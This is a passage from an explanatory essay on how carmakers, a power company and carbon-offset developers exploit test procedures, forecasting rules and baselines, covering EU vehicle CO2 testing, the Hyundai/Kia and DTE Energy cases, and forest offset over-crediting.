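| Wheels and brakes adjusted | 2% | 139.7 |
| Full battery at the start | 2% | 136.9 |
| Declared below the measured value | 4% | 131.5 |

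The car's real emissions are 14 percent above its official figure, although no single step lowered that figure by more than 4 percent. An engineer could defend each step as normal practice, and a maker that declined to take them would look worse than its competitors even if its cars were technically just as good.

### How much the coastdown test explained

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), the nonprofit group where Tietge works, tried to measure the effect of the coastdown test separately. ICCT's *Official vs. real-world road-load parameters in EU vehicle efficiency testing* (2016) used road-load data for 29 car models from four independent laboratories. The researchers needed to compare these data with the makers' official road loads, which European authorities treated as confidential. The French and German authorities supplied the official figures for 19 models.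 The British, Italian, Luxembourg and Spanish authorities declined or did not reply.

The independent road load was higher than the official one for all 19 cars. Replacing the official figure with the independent one raised CO2 emissions by an average of 7.2 percent, with a range of 0.7 to 14.5 percent.

ICCT concluded that about a third of the 40 percent gap in 2014 came from carmakers "systematically exploiting" tolerances and vague definitions in the coastdown test. The measurements support a weaker claim, because the cars dated from 2009 to 2012 and 7.2 percent is nearly a third of the 2010 gap, which was a little over 20 percent. A third of the 2014 gap would be about 13 percent, close to the figure for the worst car in the sample. Carmakers may well have become better at exploiting the test between 2010 and 2014, since the whole gap was growing, but ICCT did not measure that.

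The laboratories tested cars already in use, which might roll less freely than new ones for innocent reasons, so the 19 results in one direction don't prove gaming either. But ICCT also looked at models that makers sold in the United States, where the difference between the official road loads and the independent data changed CO2 emissions by only 1.8 percent. Wear and tear can't easily explain why the makers' figures were so much closer to the independent data in the United States than in Europe.

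American regulators published the road loads and sometimes repeated the tests. Tietge and colleagues found that the European gap between official and real-world fuel consumption began to grow faster after the EU introduced CO2 standards in 2009, while the American gap grew more slowly after fuel-economy standards returned in 2012. Both sets of standards gave carmakers a reason to want low consumption figures, but the EU had no central authority that could order recalls or impose fines.

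The growth of a gap is better evidence of gaming than its size. In 2014 the average new American car had a regulatory rating of 157 grams and emitted an estimated 206 on the road, a gap of 31 percent. Europe's figures were 123 and 169, a gap of 37 percent. The American regulatory test was simply unrealistic, and the regulators knew this, so they corrected for it when they estimated what a new standard would achieve.

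### Hyundai and Kia

In 2012 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran its own coastdown tests on production cars from many makers. Some Hyundai and Kia models had higher road loads than the companies had reported, in some cases much higher. The two companies, part of the same group, shared a testing team. Another team can immediately check a reported road load by measuring it again, which isn't possible with a forecast of a power plant's future emissions.

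The EPA then investigated how Hyundai and Kia had tested their cars. According to EPA's *Hyundai and Kia Clean Air Act Settlement* (2014), the companies tested only in a temperature range where their cars coasted farther, and prepared the tyres for the best results. In some cases they relied mainly on runs with a tailwind. From a large number of tests, they "chose favorable results rather than average results".

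Some of these choices are worse than others. Companies could plausibly argue that the rules gave them broad latitude over temperature and tyres, and that any test has to take place in some weather. A tailwind is harder to defend, because the road load is supposed to describe a car in still air. Picking the favourable results is worse because, as with the random numbers at Hamaoka, the chosen runs differ from the others only in their results.

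The law requires every car a company sells to match the description in its application for a certificate, and that description includes the road load. The companies were therefore responsible for the accuracy of the road load they reported, whatever their reasons for choosing the tests behind it. The government alleged a violation for each of about 1.2 million cars whose road load was higher than the application stated, and the EPA didn't have to settle which of the companies' testing choices the rules allowed.

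In November 2012 the companies corrected the fuel-economy ratings of many cars from the 2011 to 2013 model years and began to reimburse owners. The ratings had been too high by one to six miles per gallon, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Reaches Settlement with Hyundai And Kia*. Under the settlement of November 2014, the companies agreed to:

- pay a civil penalty of $100 million, then the largest under the Clean Air Act;
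- forfeit 4.75 million emission credits, worth more than $200 million, which matched the tonnes of greenhouse gases they had understated;
- spend about $50 million on reorganising their testing and auditing their cars.

That comes to roughly $300 per car. Until the reforms were complete, a separate team had to carry out the audits without seeing the original test data, so that its members would not know what result the company needed. The case was settled, so no court decided how much latitude the rules had allowed.

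### The new test and a reversed incentive

Europe replaced the NEDC with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) between September 2017 and 2020. The new test is longer and faster, with stricter rules for the coastdown and the battery's charge. Cars registered since 2021 must also carry a meter that records how much fuel they use on the road. National authorities must check the official values by testing cars already in use, according to a European Commission report.

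The change of test gave carmakers an odd incentive for a few years. The CO2 target for 2021, an average of 95 grams per kilometre, still depended on the old test, but the Commission had proposed to set the 2025 target 15 percent below the 2021 level, as measured by the new test. A carmaker would therefore benefit from a low result on the old test and a high one on the new. *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans*, an article by the German research institute Öko-Institut, called the incentive huge and unintentional.

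In 2018 the Commission's scientists examined 114 sets of test data. The CO2 values that makers declared under the new test were on average 4.5 percent higher than the measured values, whereas under the old test the declared values had typically been about 4 percent lower. Müller (2018) reported in *EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets* that the new declarations for some models were as much as 13 percent too high. A Commission spokesman confirmed the discrepancy.

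The scientists also found some evidence that makers set up the same car differently for the two tests. According to the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E), which obtained the Commission's papers, makers turned off the start-stop system that shuts down an idling engine, changed the pattern of gear shifts and began the test with depleted batteries. A full battery had helped them under the old test, but an empty one helped them under the new test.

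Suppose, as an invented example, that the fleet's true average under the new test is 114 grams. A 15 percent cut gives a target of 96.9 grams. If makers declare values 4.5 percent too high, the starting point rises to 119.1 grams and the target to 101.3 grams, which is only 11 percent below the true average. T&E said the manipulation would cut the stringency of the 2025 target by more than half. For that, the starting point would have to be inflated by nearly 9 percent, which is more than the declared values alone would add, so differences in test set-up would have had to account for the rest.

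The makers denied it. The German car industry association, the VDA, said that reporting higher emissions would be "counterproductive", and Volkswagen ruled out any artificial increase for its brands. This was a reasonable point, because in many countries a higher CO2 figure means a higher tax on the car. T&E thought makers would therefore have to collude, since one that inflated its figures alone would lose customers. Part of the 4.5 percent could also be innocent, because engineers who are new to a test and expect authorities to recheck the results might declare a cautiously high figure. Caution would not explain turning off the start-stop system, but the Commission said only that it had "some" evidence on test set-up.

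Even so, this is some of the clearest evidence in these cases that choices follow incentives. In the German banking study, the estimates were all skewed in the same direction, so sincere optimism could explain some of the pattern. Here, within a few years and on the same kind of car, the same industry's figures were skewed low when low figures helped it and high when high figures did, whereas optimism should have skewed them low both times.

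The Commission proposed basing future targets on measured rather than declared values, and requiring carmakers to use the same set-up for both tests.

### The gap since 2018

The new test brought the official figures much closer to actual fuel consumption on the road. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge, 2024) measured the gap between the two using fuel records that German drivers post on a public website. For cars registered in 2018, the gap was 32.7 percent under the old test and 7.7 percent under the new one. By 2022 the gap under the new test had risen to 14.1 percent.

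The on-board meters show a larger gap, but one that grew more slowly. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*, analysed data from about 8 million cars and found a gap of 18 percent for those registered in 2021 and 19 percent for those registered in 2023. Using data from the drivers' website, they found a gap of 11 to 12 percent for the same years, lower than Dornoff and colleagues had found. The size of the gap depends on who reports the data and how the researchers process it, but the gap rises in every series.

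These figures leave out plug-in hybrids, which have an engine and a battery that the owner can charge from the mains. For these cars, Díaz and colleagues found gaps of 265 percent in 2021 and 401 percent in 2023, which are too large for any choice of tyres to produce.

### The utility factor

A laboratory tests a plug-in hybrid in two conditions. In charge-depleting mode, the car starts with a full battery and mostly runs it down. In charge-sustaining mode, the battery is already low and the engine does most of the work. The official figure is a weighted average of the two, and the weight is called the utility factor (UF):

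official CO2 = UF × CO2 in charge-depleting mode + (1 − UF) × CO2 in charge-sustaining mode

The utility factor is the share of distance that the rules assume the car will cover in charge-depleting mode. It comes from a fixed curve, for which Ariadne's *Real-world Fuel Consumption and Potential Future Regulation of Plug-In Hybrid Electric Vehicles*, a German research project's analysis, gives the constants:

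UF = 1 − exp[−(c₁(x/d) + c₂(x/d)² + … + c₁₀(x/d)¹⁰)]

Here x is the car's electric range, c₁ to c₁₀ are constants, and d is a scaling distance. The utility factor rises with range and falls as d increases. The original curve used a d of 800 km and was based on the assumption that owners began each day's driving with a full battery.

In this case regulators wrote the favourable assumption, not carmakers. Europe has since raised d once, in 2025, and planned to raise it again. The table applies the curve for each value of d to a hypothetical car with a range of 80 km that emits nothing in charge-depleting mode and 160 grams in charge-sustaining mode. The last column gives the average gap that real plug-in hybrids would have under each curve, as estimated in *Regulatory adjustments for plug-in hybrid vehicles in Europe* (Plötz, Gnann and colleagues, 2026).

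| Curve | d (km) | Utility factor at 80 km | Official CO2 (g/km) | Average gap, real cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until 2024 | 800 | 86% | 22 | Over 300% |
| 2025 correction | 2,200 | 59% | 66 | About 100% |
| Planned second correction | 4,260 | 38% | 99 | About 40% |
| Fitted to road data | About 7,200 | 25% | 120 | About 20% |

The car is the same in every row. Its official emissions rise more than fivefold because the assumption about its owner changes.

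Owners charge their cars less often than the original curve assumed, and the engine can also run in charge-depleting mode, because the rules define that mode by whether the battery's charge falls on average. Ariadne found that plug-in hybrids covered 42 percent of their distance in this mode but only 31 percent with the engine off. According to Plötz and colleagues, the cars burned an average of 2.8 litres per 100 km even in charge-depleting mode. An owner who always plugged in would therefore still emit an average of about 64 grams of CO2 per kilometre, well above the typical official figure.

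Makers could design cars to suit the curve. A bigger battery lengthens the electric range, which lowers the official figure even if the owner never plugs the car in. T&E found that cars registered in 2023 had an average electric range 25 percent longer than those registered in 2021, but emitted 5 percent more on the road. A longer range is a real improvement that some drivers use, so this is not gaming a model in the usual sense. The makers did not choose the assumption, but they built cars that scored well under it and later lobbied to keep it.

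### The latest road data and the frozen correction

The EU publishes the on-board meter readings each year. In the data released in 2025, plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted 138 grams per kilometre on the road, compared with an official figure of 28, according to T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*. In the 2026 release, those registered in 2024 emitted 145 grams, compared with an official 24. Ordinary combustion-engine cars emitted 169 grams, so plug-in hybrids emitted only 14 percent less at the exhaust.

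The newest figure comes from 220,000 plug-in hybrids and may be a little too high. Most of the data come from garages and inspections, so high-mileage cars probably enter the records sooner, and Ariadne notes that company cars have a larger gap than private ones. The cars were also rated under the original curve. The 2025 correction would have removed a large part of the gap, but far from all of it.

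The second correction, for newly approved models, was due on 29 November 2026. The European carmakers' association, ACEA, wanted the EU to cancel it, and a draft in the European Parliament had already proposed suspending future corrections, according to electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026). On 28 November, the Commission proposed keeping the 2025 curve until January 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 km (Tuoi Tre News, *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030*, 2026).

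The freeze would apply retroactively from 29 November. Business Quarter's *EU proposes delay to hybrid emissions changes* (2026) explains that the Commission has put it to a technical committee of member states, and that both the member states and the Parliament can object. The committee is due to vote on 8 December, according to *Good on Paper* (2026) by the pseudonymous analyst LeRaffl. The Commission plans to use road data to update the utility factor regularly from 2030.

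The freeze keeps the official emissions figure for the invented car in the table 33 grams per kilometre lower than it would otherwise be. If such cars made up a tenth of a maker's sales, its fleet average would be 3.3 grams lower. The fine for missing the fleet target is 95 euros per gram for every new car sold, so a maker already over its target would save about 315 euros on each car, including non-hybrids. This is an upper limit for now, because the second correction would at first have applied only to newly approved models.

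The Commission argues that the freeze gives makers time to invest in better plug-in hybrids and encourages them to build cars with longer ranges. Longer ranges could help, but the road data do not support treating these cars more generously. When Plötz and colleagues repeated their calculations using only long-range plug-in hybrids, every version required a larger d, which means the curve overstated electric driving even more for those cars than for plug-in hybrids in general.

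## The emissions forecast for DTE Energy's Monroe power plant

Fuel records from the road can expose an official rating that is too low because carmakers do not control how people drive, but a power company controls how much its plant runs. In March 2010 DTE Energy forecast what one unit of its Monroe plant, the largest coal-fired plant in Michigan, would emit after an overhaul. The EPA sued over the forecast, and the case went twice to the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The judges had to decide whether a regulator may challenge a company's assumption if the company followed the procedure for making it.

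### When an overhaul requires a permit

Under the Clean Air Act, old power plants can run without modern pollution controls until their owners modify them in a way that significantly increases emissions. An increase of 40 tons a year counts as significant for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen oxides. Before starting construction on such a change, the owner needs a permit under a programme called New Source Review, and the permit requires the best available controls. According to the Sixth Circuit's *USA v. DTE Energy* (2013), DTE was spending $1.7 billion on these controls at Monroe, and the EPA's expert expected them to cut sulphur dioxide from the unit in dispute by at least 95 percent.

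The owner calculates the increase itself. Pruitt (2017), in *New Source Review Preconstruction Permitting Requirements*, a memo by the head of the EPA at the time, quotes the rules. For a power plant they come to four steps:

1. Forecast the unit's highest annual emissions in any of the five years after the work (ten years in some cases where the work raises its capacity).
2. Subtract the baseline, the unit's average annual emissions over 24 consecutive months. The company can choose any such period from the five years before the project.
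3. Subtract any part of the increase that the unit could have accommodated during the baseline period and that is also unrelated to the work, such as extra running to meet growth in demand.
4. Compare the remainder with the threshold.

The third step, the demand-growth exclusion, exists because the law covers only increases that the work causes. The EPA once used a simpler test, which compared a plant's past emissions with the most it could emit after the work. A court struck that test down for power plants in 1990 because the test assumed they would run continuously. In 1998 the EPA suggested dropping the exclusion, noting that the agency had no specific test for telling demand growth from the effects of the work, but it kept the exclusion and relied on companies' records instead.

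### How an increase becomes zero

Suppose a hypothetical coal unit emits 80 tons of sulphur dioxide a year for every percent of the year it runs. In the second and third years of the five before an overhaul, it ran 70 percent of the time and could have run 85 percent of the time. In the last two of those years, breakdowns reduced these figures to 60 and 65 percent. The owner forecasts that after the overhaul the unit will run 80 percent of the time and emit 6,400 tons a year.

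| Baseline period | Baseline (tons) | Forecast rise | Rise the unit could have accommodated | Smallest increase that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last two years | 4,800 | 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Second and third years | 5,600 | 800 | 800 | 0 |

Choosing the earlier period halves the rise. It also makes all of the remaining 800 tons eligible for the exclusion, because the unit was in better condition during that period. To get below 40 tons, the owner still has to attribute more than 95 percent of the remaining rise to demand rather than to the overhaul. That claim is doubtful, since the unit could no longer run 80 percent of the time without the overhaul.

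### DTE's 7,797 tons

DTE's overhaul of Unit 2 took 83 days, 600 workers and $65 million. The company replaced large parts of the boiler's tubing and piping, among other things. It sent its calculation to Michigan's environmental agency the day before work began, and the agency took no action.

The forecast came from PROMOD, a model that uses inputs such as fuel prices and expected breakdowns to predict how much each unit will run. It showed emissions peaking in 2013, with an increase of 4,096 tons of nitrogen oxides and 3,701 tons of sulphur dioxide, each roughly 100 times the threshold. DTE then attributed all 7,797 tons to demand growth and subtracted them, leaving an increase of zero. It had to subtract at least about 99 percent of the increase to avoid needing a permit.

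The company gave most of its reasons after the EPA asked for them. It expected coal to be cheap relative to natural gas, which would raise demand for power from its coal plants. It also planned a long outage at Unit 1 in 2013 and none at Unit 2, so Unit 2 would have to make up some of the lost output. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that joined the case, pointed out that in the same modelling, total demand on DTE's system fell after the project. The two forecasts could both be right, because one unit can run more while the system as a whole runs less.

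The EPA's expert ran DTE's model with and without the effects of the overhaul, changing no other input. He concluded that Unit 2 would break down less and so generate more electricity and more pollution. The Sixth Circuit's *USA v. DTE Energy Co* (2017) adds that outages had stopped the unit almost 20 percent of the time, and that the overhaul would let it run at least 12 more days a year. Running about 4 percent more would add 40 tons of pollution a year at any unit that already emits more than about 1,000 tons.

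The rerun is better evidence than DTE's list of reasons because it isolates the effect of the work. But no trial tested it, and DTE disputed the facts. One of its vice presidents said the unit had been available for more of the baseline period than DTE expected to use it afterwards. According to the EPA, DTE also relied on its principal environmental engineer's belief that replacing boiler tubes could not increase emissions. If he did believe that, the exclusion was a bad assumption rather than a calculated one. The court opinions contain nothing like the JPMorgan emails.

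### What counts as second-guessing

The district court first ruled for DTE in 2011, because it held that the EPA could not sue until emissions had risen. The appeals court reversed that ruling in 2013 by two votes to one. Judge Rogers, who wrote the opinion, described the rules as a "middle road". The EPA could sue at once if a company made no forecast, used a baseline from outside the allowed period or applied the wrong threshold. But it could not "second-guess" forecasts, because companies would then effectively need approval for every project and might put off even changes that would make the air cleaner.

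Judge Batchelder dissented. She thought the dispute was moot because emissions had fallen. She also wrote that letting the EPA challenge a forecast in court differed from requiring its approval only in which side was the plaintiff.

The district court ruled for DTE again in 2014. It took the ban on second-guessing to mean that the EPA could conduct only a "surface review". When the case returned to the same three judges in 2017, each understood the 2013 opinion differently.

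Judge Daughtrey, who had joined that opinion, later wrote that the phrase about second-guessing was not part of the ruling. The exclusion depends on facts, so the EPA must be able to examine them, but DTE had supplied almost none. A company may start building without waiting for the EPA, but it does so "at its own risk".

Rogers dissented. In his view, the EPA objected to how DTE interpreted its information, which method it used and how fully it explained itself, and the rules prescribed none of these. He would still have let the EPA sue a company that gave no explanation, or that excluded emissions it had concluded were related to the work. Under that standard, a company would have complied if it explained its figure of zero and sincerely believed it.

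Batchelder agreed with Rogers that DTE should win. But she thought the 2013 decision had already allowed the EPA to use its own expert's forecast against the company, and that she had to follow that decision. Her vote gave the EPA a majority, so the agency could continue its case. She refused to join any reasoning that went beyond the earlier opinion, and the court never agreed on how closely a regulator may examine an assumption like DTE's.

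### Emissions after the overhaul

DTE's best argument was that the law is supposed to prevent increases in emissions, and Monroe's emissions had not increased. They were below the baseline in 2011 and 2012, and in 2017 Rogers wrote that they had not exceeded it in any year since the work. The district judge said he was "bewildered" about what the EPA stood to gain.

However, soon after the EPA sued, the court ordered DTE not to use Unit 2 more than it had before the overhaul. The EPA also noted that DTE deliberately managed the cost of the unit's electricity to keep emissions from increasing. A company that knows a regulator will track its emissions for five years has a strong incentive to keep them down. The later data therefore cannot show how much the unit would have emitted if DTE had run it as the market required, a counterfactual that, like the baseline of a carbon offset, nobody can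 observe.

Demand for electricity also fell after the overhaul. DTE had expected growing demand to add 7,797 tons of emissions, but neither the growth nor the extra emissions appeared. Its forecast of zero was right, but not for the reason it gave. In 2017, all three judges accepted that, under the earlier ruling, actual emissions could not settle whether the company had made its forecast properly.

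Rogers did not object to a company holding its emissions down, which he thought was the purpose of the law. The EPA worried that DTE could let them rise after five years, when the agency presumes that an increase is unrelated to the work. Rogers replied that the EPA can overcome that presumption and that the law sets no time limit. That is true, but the EPA would then have to separate the effect of an old overhaul from the effects of everything that had changed since, a harder problem than the one it could not settle with DTE in 2010.

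The two sides also measured harm differently. The EPA and the Sierra Club said that avoiding the permit let DTE delay controls on Unit 2 for four years, causing about 90 premature deaths and $500 million in costs a year. Their estimate compared the unit's emissions with what they would have been with the controls, whereas DTE compared them with the unit's past emissions. The 2013 opinion favoured DTE's comparison, because Congress had not required every old plant to modernise eventually.

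### The enforcement memo and the settlement

On 7 December 2017, Scott Pruitt told EPA staff how the agency would handle such forecasts. DTE had already asked the Supreme Court to take its case, according to E&E News' *Pruitt backs off enforcement of power plant program*.

Pruitt wrote that a company that follows the calculation procedure and keeps the required records has met its obligations before construction, unless it makes a "clear error" such as using the wrong threshold. The EPA would not substitute its judgment for the company's, and would normally sue only if actual emissions rose significantly. A company could also count its intention to hold emissions down as a reason to forecast no increase, without having to make that intention binding.

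This moves the check from the assumption to the outcome. It can work if the EPA watches emissions closely, but a company whose emissions do rise can again attribute the rise to demand. Rogers thought the EPA need not defer to the company at that stage. There may also be less to watch, because the exclusion can remove the duty to monitor. As the Sixth Circuit described the rules in 2013, a company that needs the exclusion to get below half the threshold must keep a record, but need not report its calculation or track emissions afterwards. (DTE did report its emissions.)

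The lawsuit ended without a ruling on DTE's assumption. The Department of Justice's *Notice of Lodging of Proposed Consent Decree Under the Clean Air Act* (2020) announced a settlement in May 2020, and the court approved it in July. DTE paid a $1.8 million fine and had to spend $5.5 million to replace buses, as S&P Global (2020) reported. It also agreed to install controls or switch to natural gas at four other power stations, and to meet enforceable limits at Monroe, according to the EPA. Unit 2 already had its controls by then. In a separate agreement that the federal government opposed, DTE promised the Sierra Club that it would retire six coal-fired boilers.

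The fine alone would not deter many companies, because putting off $100 million of spending for four years saves about $18 million at 5 percent interest. But the work at the other power stations presumably cost DTE far more than the fine, and penalties can be much larger when a case reaches judgment. *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects*, a briefing by the law firm Sidley, describes a ruling over a coke plant, EES Coke, that included a $100 million civil penalty.

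### The rules in 2026

Pruitt's policy is in force again. Michael Regan, who led the EPA under the next administration, revoked it in December 2022, as Reilly reported in *EPA revokes Trump-era air permitting policy* (2022). His successor, Lee Zeldin, restored it in September 2025, effective immediately. In *EPA Policy on Enforceability and Use of the Actual-to-Projected-Actual Applicability Test* (2025), Zeldin complained that Regan had given no reasons and offered no alternative, and noted that no court had clarified the issues since. The memo limits only what the EPA chooses to do. It does not change the regulations, and environmental groups can still sue under the Clean Air Act.

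A 2020 rule also gives companies more room in the first stage of the calculation by letting them count decreases in emissions as well as increases. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule on 28 July 2026, according to Liskow & Lewis' *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s NSR “Project Emissions Accounting” Rule* (2026). If a project adds 100 tons at one boiler and the company forecasts a cut of 70 tons at another, the total is 30 and the project needs no permit. In 2024 the EPA proposed making such forecast cuts enforceable and requiring more monitoring, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 (*EPA Withdraws Pollution-Accounting Proposal, Leaving Permit Math Mostly Alone*). The court left open the possibility of challenges to particular projects, as Guillén reported in *DC Circuit upholds Pruitt-era EPA air permitting policy* (2026).

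A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *New Source Review Permitting Improvement Act*, would go further. A change would count as increasing emissions only if it raised the most a plant can emit in an hour. A committee approved the bill 28 to 23 in January 2026, and it has been on the House calendar since April, according to its page on wtfvote.us. An hourly test would leave a company much less to assume about future demand. It would also not count an overhaul that lets a unit run more hours at the same hourly rate, which is what the EPA said DTE's overhaul would do.

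## Forest carbon offsets and the choice of baseline

DTE could pick the years for its baseline, but the baseline was still an average of pollution that its plant had emitted. The baseline for a forest carbon credit is hypothetical. It is the amount of carbon the forest would have held if the landowner had not been paid. The landowner earns credits for the difference between the carbon that surveyors measure in the forest and this baseline, which nobody can measure.

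Each credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air, and a polluter who buys it can emit another tonne. If the trees would have stood anyway, total emissions go up.

### Upfront credits in California

California caps emissions from its large polluters and lets them meet part of their obligation with offset credits. By September 2020 the California Air Resources Board (CARB), which runs the programme, had issued about 193 million. Around 63 percent were "upfront" credits for forests. An owner receives these at the start, for carbon already in the trees, on the assumption that the owner would otherwise have cut some of them down. Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, describe the calculation:

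1. Surveyors measure the carbon in the project's trees.
2. The owner models how the forest would be logged and regrow over the next 100 years without the payment, and averages the carbon it would hold.
3. That average cannot fall below "common practice", the average for similar forests in the region, which comes from US Forest Service survey plots.
4. The upfront credits are the measured carbon minus the modelled average, with some adjustments for things like carbon stored in timber.

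The logging plan in the second step has to be legal and financially feasible, but the owner doesn't have to intend to follow it. Planning heavier logging earns more credits, and nearly all developers modelled as much logging as the rules allowed. In 89 percent of the projects, the baseline was within 5 percent of common practice, and the median difference was zero. One project's developers used linear optimisation to get the baseline as close to the floor as possible, according to its public documents.

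Some owners might have logged down to the regional average or below it, but Badgley and colleagues think it implausible that almost all of them would have. Choosing a logging plan because it puts the baseline at the floor, which is the regional average, is gaming, even though the owners hid nothing and CARB had set the floor to limit such gaming. Once almost all baselines were at the floor, the number of credits depended mainly on the regional average.

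### Forests that were already above average

CARB's regions were large and varied. The Southern Cascades region combines three smaller areas that the Forest Service treats as ecologically distinct. Conifer forests hold an average of 150.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre in the wet western area, and 120.6 and 100.6 in the two drier areas. The average for the whole region is 121.8, so an average forest in the western area starts 28.7 tonnes per acre above it. At the 2021 price of $13.67 a credit, and before adjustments, the owner of 10,000 such acres could earn about $3.9 million without changing how they manage the forest. Most of the region's projects are in the western area.

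To measure the effect across the programme, Badgley and colleagues transcribed the records of 65 projects, which had earned 102.1 million upfront credits. They identified each project's forest type from its mix of tree species and recalculated common practice from survey plots of the same type in the same region. They then worked out how many credits each project would have received if its baseline had stopped at the new floor instead of the old one.

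They estimated that CARB had issued 30.0 million credits too many, or 29.4 percent of the total, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 20.5 to 38.6 million. The excess credits were worth about 410 million dollars. The estimate tests only whether CARB compared each forest with others like it, so it doesn't depend on knowing what the owners would have done without the credits. It also leaves out any credits that were worthless for other reasons.

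One project in New Mexico consisted mainly of Douglas fir and ponderosa pine, but the rules allowed it to enrol as pinyon and juniper woodland. CARB's early tables gave that woodland a common practice of zero, so any forest there would have qualified. The project received 4.4 million upfront credits. It held less carbon than the average for similar forests, so by that comparison it should have received none.

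The new averages have weaknesses too. A few projects on the northern California coast appear to have received too few credits, because tanoak trees now dominate their forests and the method compares them with other tanoak forests. But tanoak often takes over after loggers remove more valuable conifers, which may well grow back. In Alaska, more than 9.5 million credits were based on 79 survey plots, too few for any method to produce a precise average.

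CARB defends the large regions in its documents by saying that combining areas changes common practice by no more than 10 percent, but in the Southern Cascades, common practice is 19 percent below the western area's own average. A better argument for the programme's design is that upfront credits reward owners for protecting forests that hold unusually large amounts of carbon, and help to pay for surveys. Another is that standard averages replaced an older approach in which each project argued for its own baseline, which had produced many suspect claims. Later research by the Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, also found that the programme had overestimated carbon storage in one ecologically diverse region.

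### Self-selection

A baseline set at an accurate regional average can still produce credits that represent no benefit to the climate. If a region is half wet forest, holding 150 tonnes an acre, and half dry forest, holding 90, the average is 120. If no owner plans to change anything and all of them have to take part, earning credits above the average and paying for them below it, the gains and losses cancel out. But taking part is voluntary, so the owners of wet forest join and earn 30 credits an acre, while the owners of dry forest stay out.

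This region is a case of adverse selection, in which nobody gamed a model. The owners of wet forest joined because someone offered them money, and the owners for whom the rule was unfavourable had no reason to join. Those who joined did not choose the average, and they may never have wondered how CARB calculated it.

A developer who studies the map and signs up land only where the average is too low is acting more deliberately. He chooses what to put into the model without changing the model itself, much as Hagan wanted to do with JPMorgan's trading positions. The clustering of projects in the western Cascades is consistent with either explanation, and the project records aren't enough to tell which is correct.

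If an owner has designed a logging plan to reach the floor, an auditor can at least ask what the owner would really have done. But at a self-selected project, the survey is accurate, the average is the official one and the owner has followed every instruction, so only whoever writes the rule can correct the problem.

### Forecasting deforestation in the tropics

Projects that protect tropical forests use a different calculation. Under a scheme known as REDD+, they earn credits when their forest loses fewer trees than a baseline predicted. Most of these projects sell to companies that buy credits voluntarily, and most have used one of four methods approved by Verra, which runs the largest certification scheme for such credits.

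A forest worth protecting has usually lost few trees, so a forecast based on its own history would show little deforestation. The developer instead measures past deforestation in a larger "reference region" and uses it to forecast what would happen to the project's forest without the project. West, Bomfim and Haya (2024), in *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*, show how much discretion the developer had in making this forecast.

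The reference region was supposed to resemble the project in things like slope, roads and the causes of deforestation. Two of the four methods generally required values within 10 percent of the project's and one within 20 percent, while the fourth set no range. A project in the Democratic Republic of Congo used a reference region about 650 kilometres away, which was apparently more heavily populated and closer to major markets.

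The historical deforestation record used for the baseline usually began five to ten years before the project. Developers could extend its trend or, under three of the four methods, carry its average forward. In an invented example, the reference region's yearly deforestation rose steadily from 0.2 to 1.1 percent over ten years. The project protects 100,000 hectares, which then lose 0.4 percent a year.

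| Forecast for the next ten years | Baseline, per year | Deforestation avoided, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten years | 0.65% | 250 ha |
| Average of the last five years | 0.90% | 500 ha |
| Rising trend continues | 1.65% | 1,250 ha |

The third developer gets five times as many credits as the first for the same forest.

Under the two most popular methods, the developer also used software to map which parts of the region were most likely to lose their trees, then assigned the forecast deforestation to the riskiest parts first. Only deforestation assigned to land inside the project counted towards its baseline. West, Bomfim and Haya tried two standard algorithms under the same method for a project in Brazil. One assigned 320 hectares of deforestation to the project in its first five years, and the other assigned 8,713.

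They calculated seven alternative baselines for each of four projects, using options that Verra's methods allowed. The table gives deforestation over each project's first five years.

| Project | Official baseline (ha) | Lowest alternative (ha) | Highest alternative (ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 3,199 | 311 | 8,713 |
| Colombia | 6,428 | 840 | 2,373 |
| DR Congo | 30,544 | 10,020 | 28,887 |
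| Peru | 17,056 | 2,843 | 21,466 |

Over the full study periods, the highest alternative was on average more than 14 times the lowest, and 23 of the 28 alternatives were below the official baseline. It looks as if developers preferred high baselines, but those in Brazil and Peru could apparently have claimed much more than they did, so they were either restrained or unaware of what the other algorithm would give. The official figures for Colombia and Congo are above every alternative, partly because the developers used different data and, in Congo, the distant reference region.

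### Matched control areas

Researchers can't observe the baseline either, but they can estimate it afterwards from similar forests that nobody protected. They can use a synthetic control, which is a weighted blend of unprotected areas whose past deforestation matches the project's. If a project's forest used to lose 0.3 percent a year, an equal blend of one area that lost 0.1 percent and another that lost 0.5 percent would match it. If those areas then lose 0.2 and 0.8 percent, the baseline is 0.5 percent, and a project that still loses 0.3 percent has prevented the loss of 0.2 percent a year. If beef prices collapsed or a new government cracked down on illegal logging, the unprotected areas would lose fewer trees and the baseline would fall, whereas a forecast made before the project began would stay the same.

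*Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to 26 project sites in six countries. It reported that most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation and that the others had reduced it by much less than they claimed.

*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations covering 44 projects. Some used synthetic controls, and others paired small plots of project forest with unprotected plots that had similar slopes, travel times and surrounding forest. The results for the projects were more favourable than in 2023. Deforestation was lower than in the controls for 36 of the 44, though the reduction was statistically significant in only 12. The results for the credits were no more favourable than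 in 2023, as the projects together had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported, with a confidence interval of 5.4 to 26.5.

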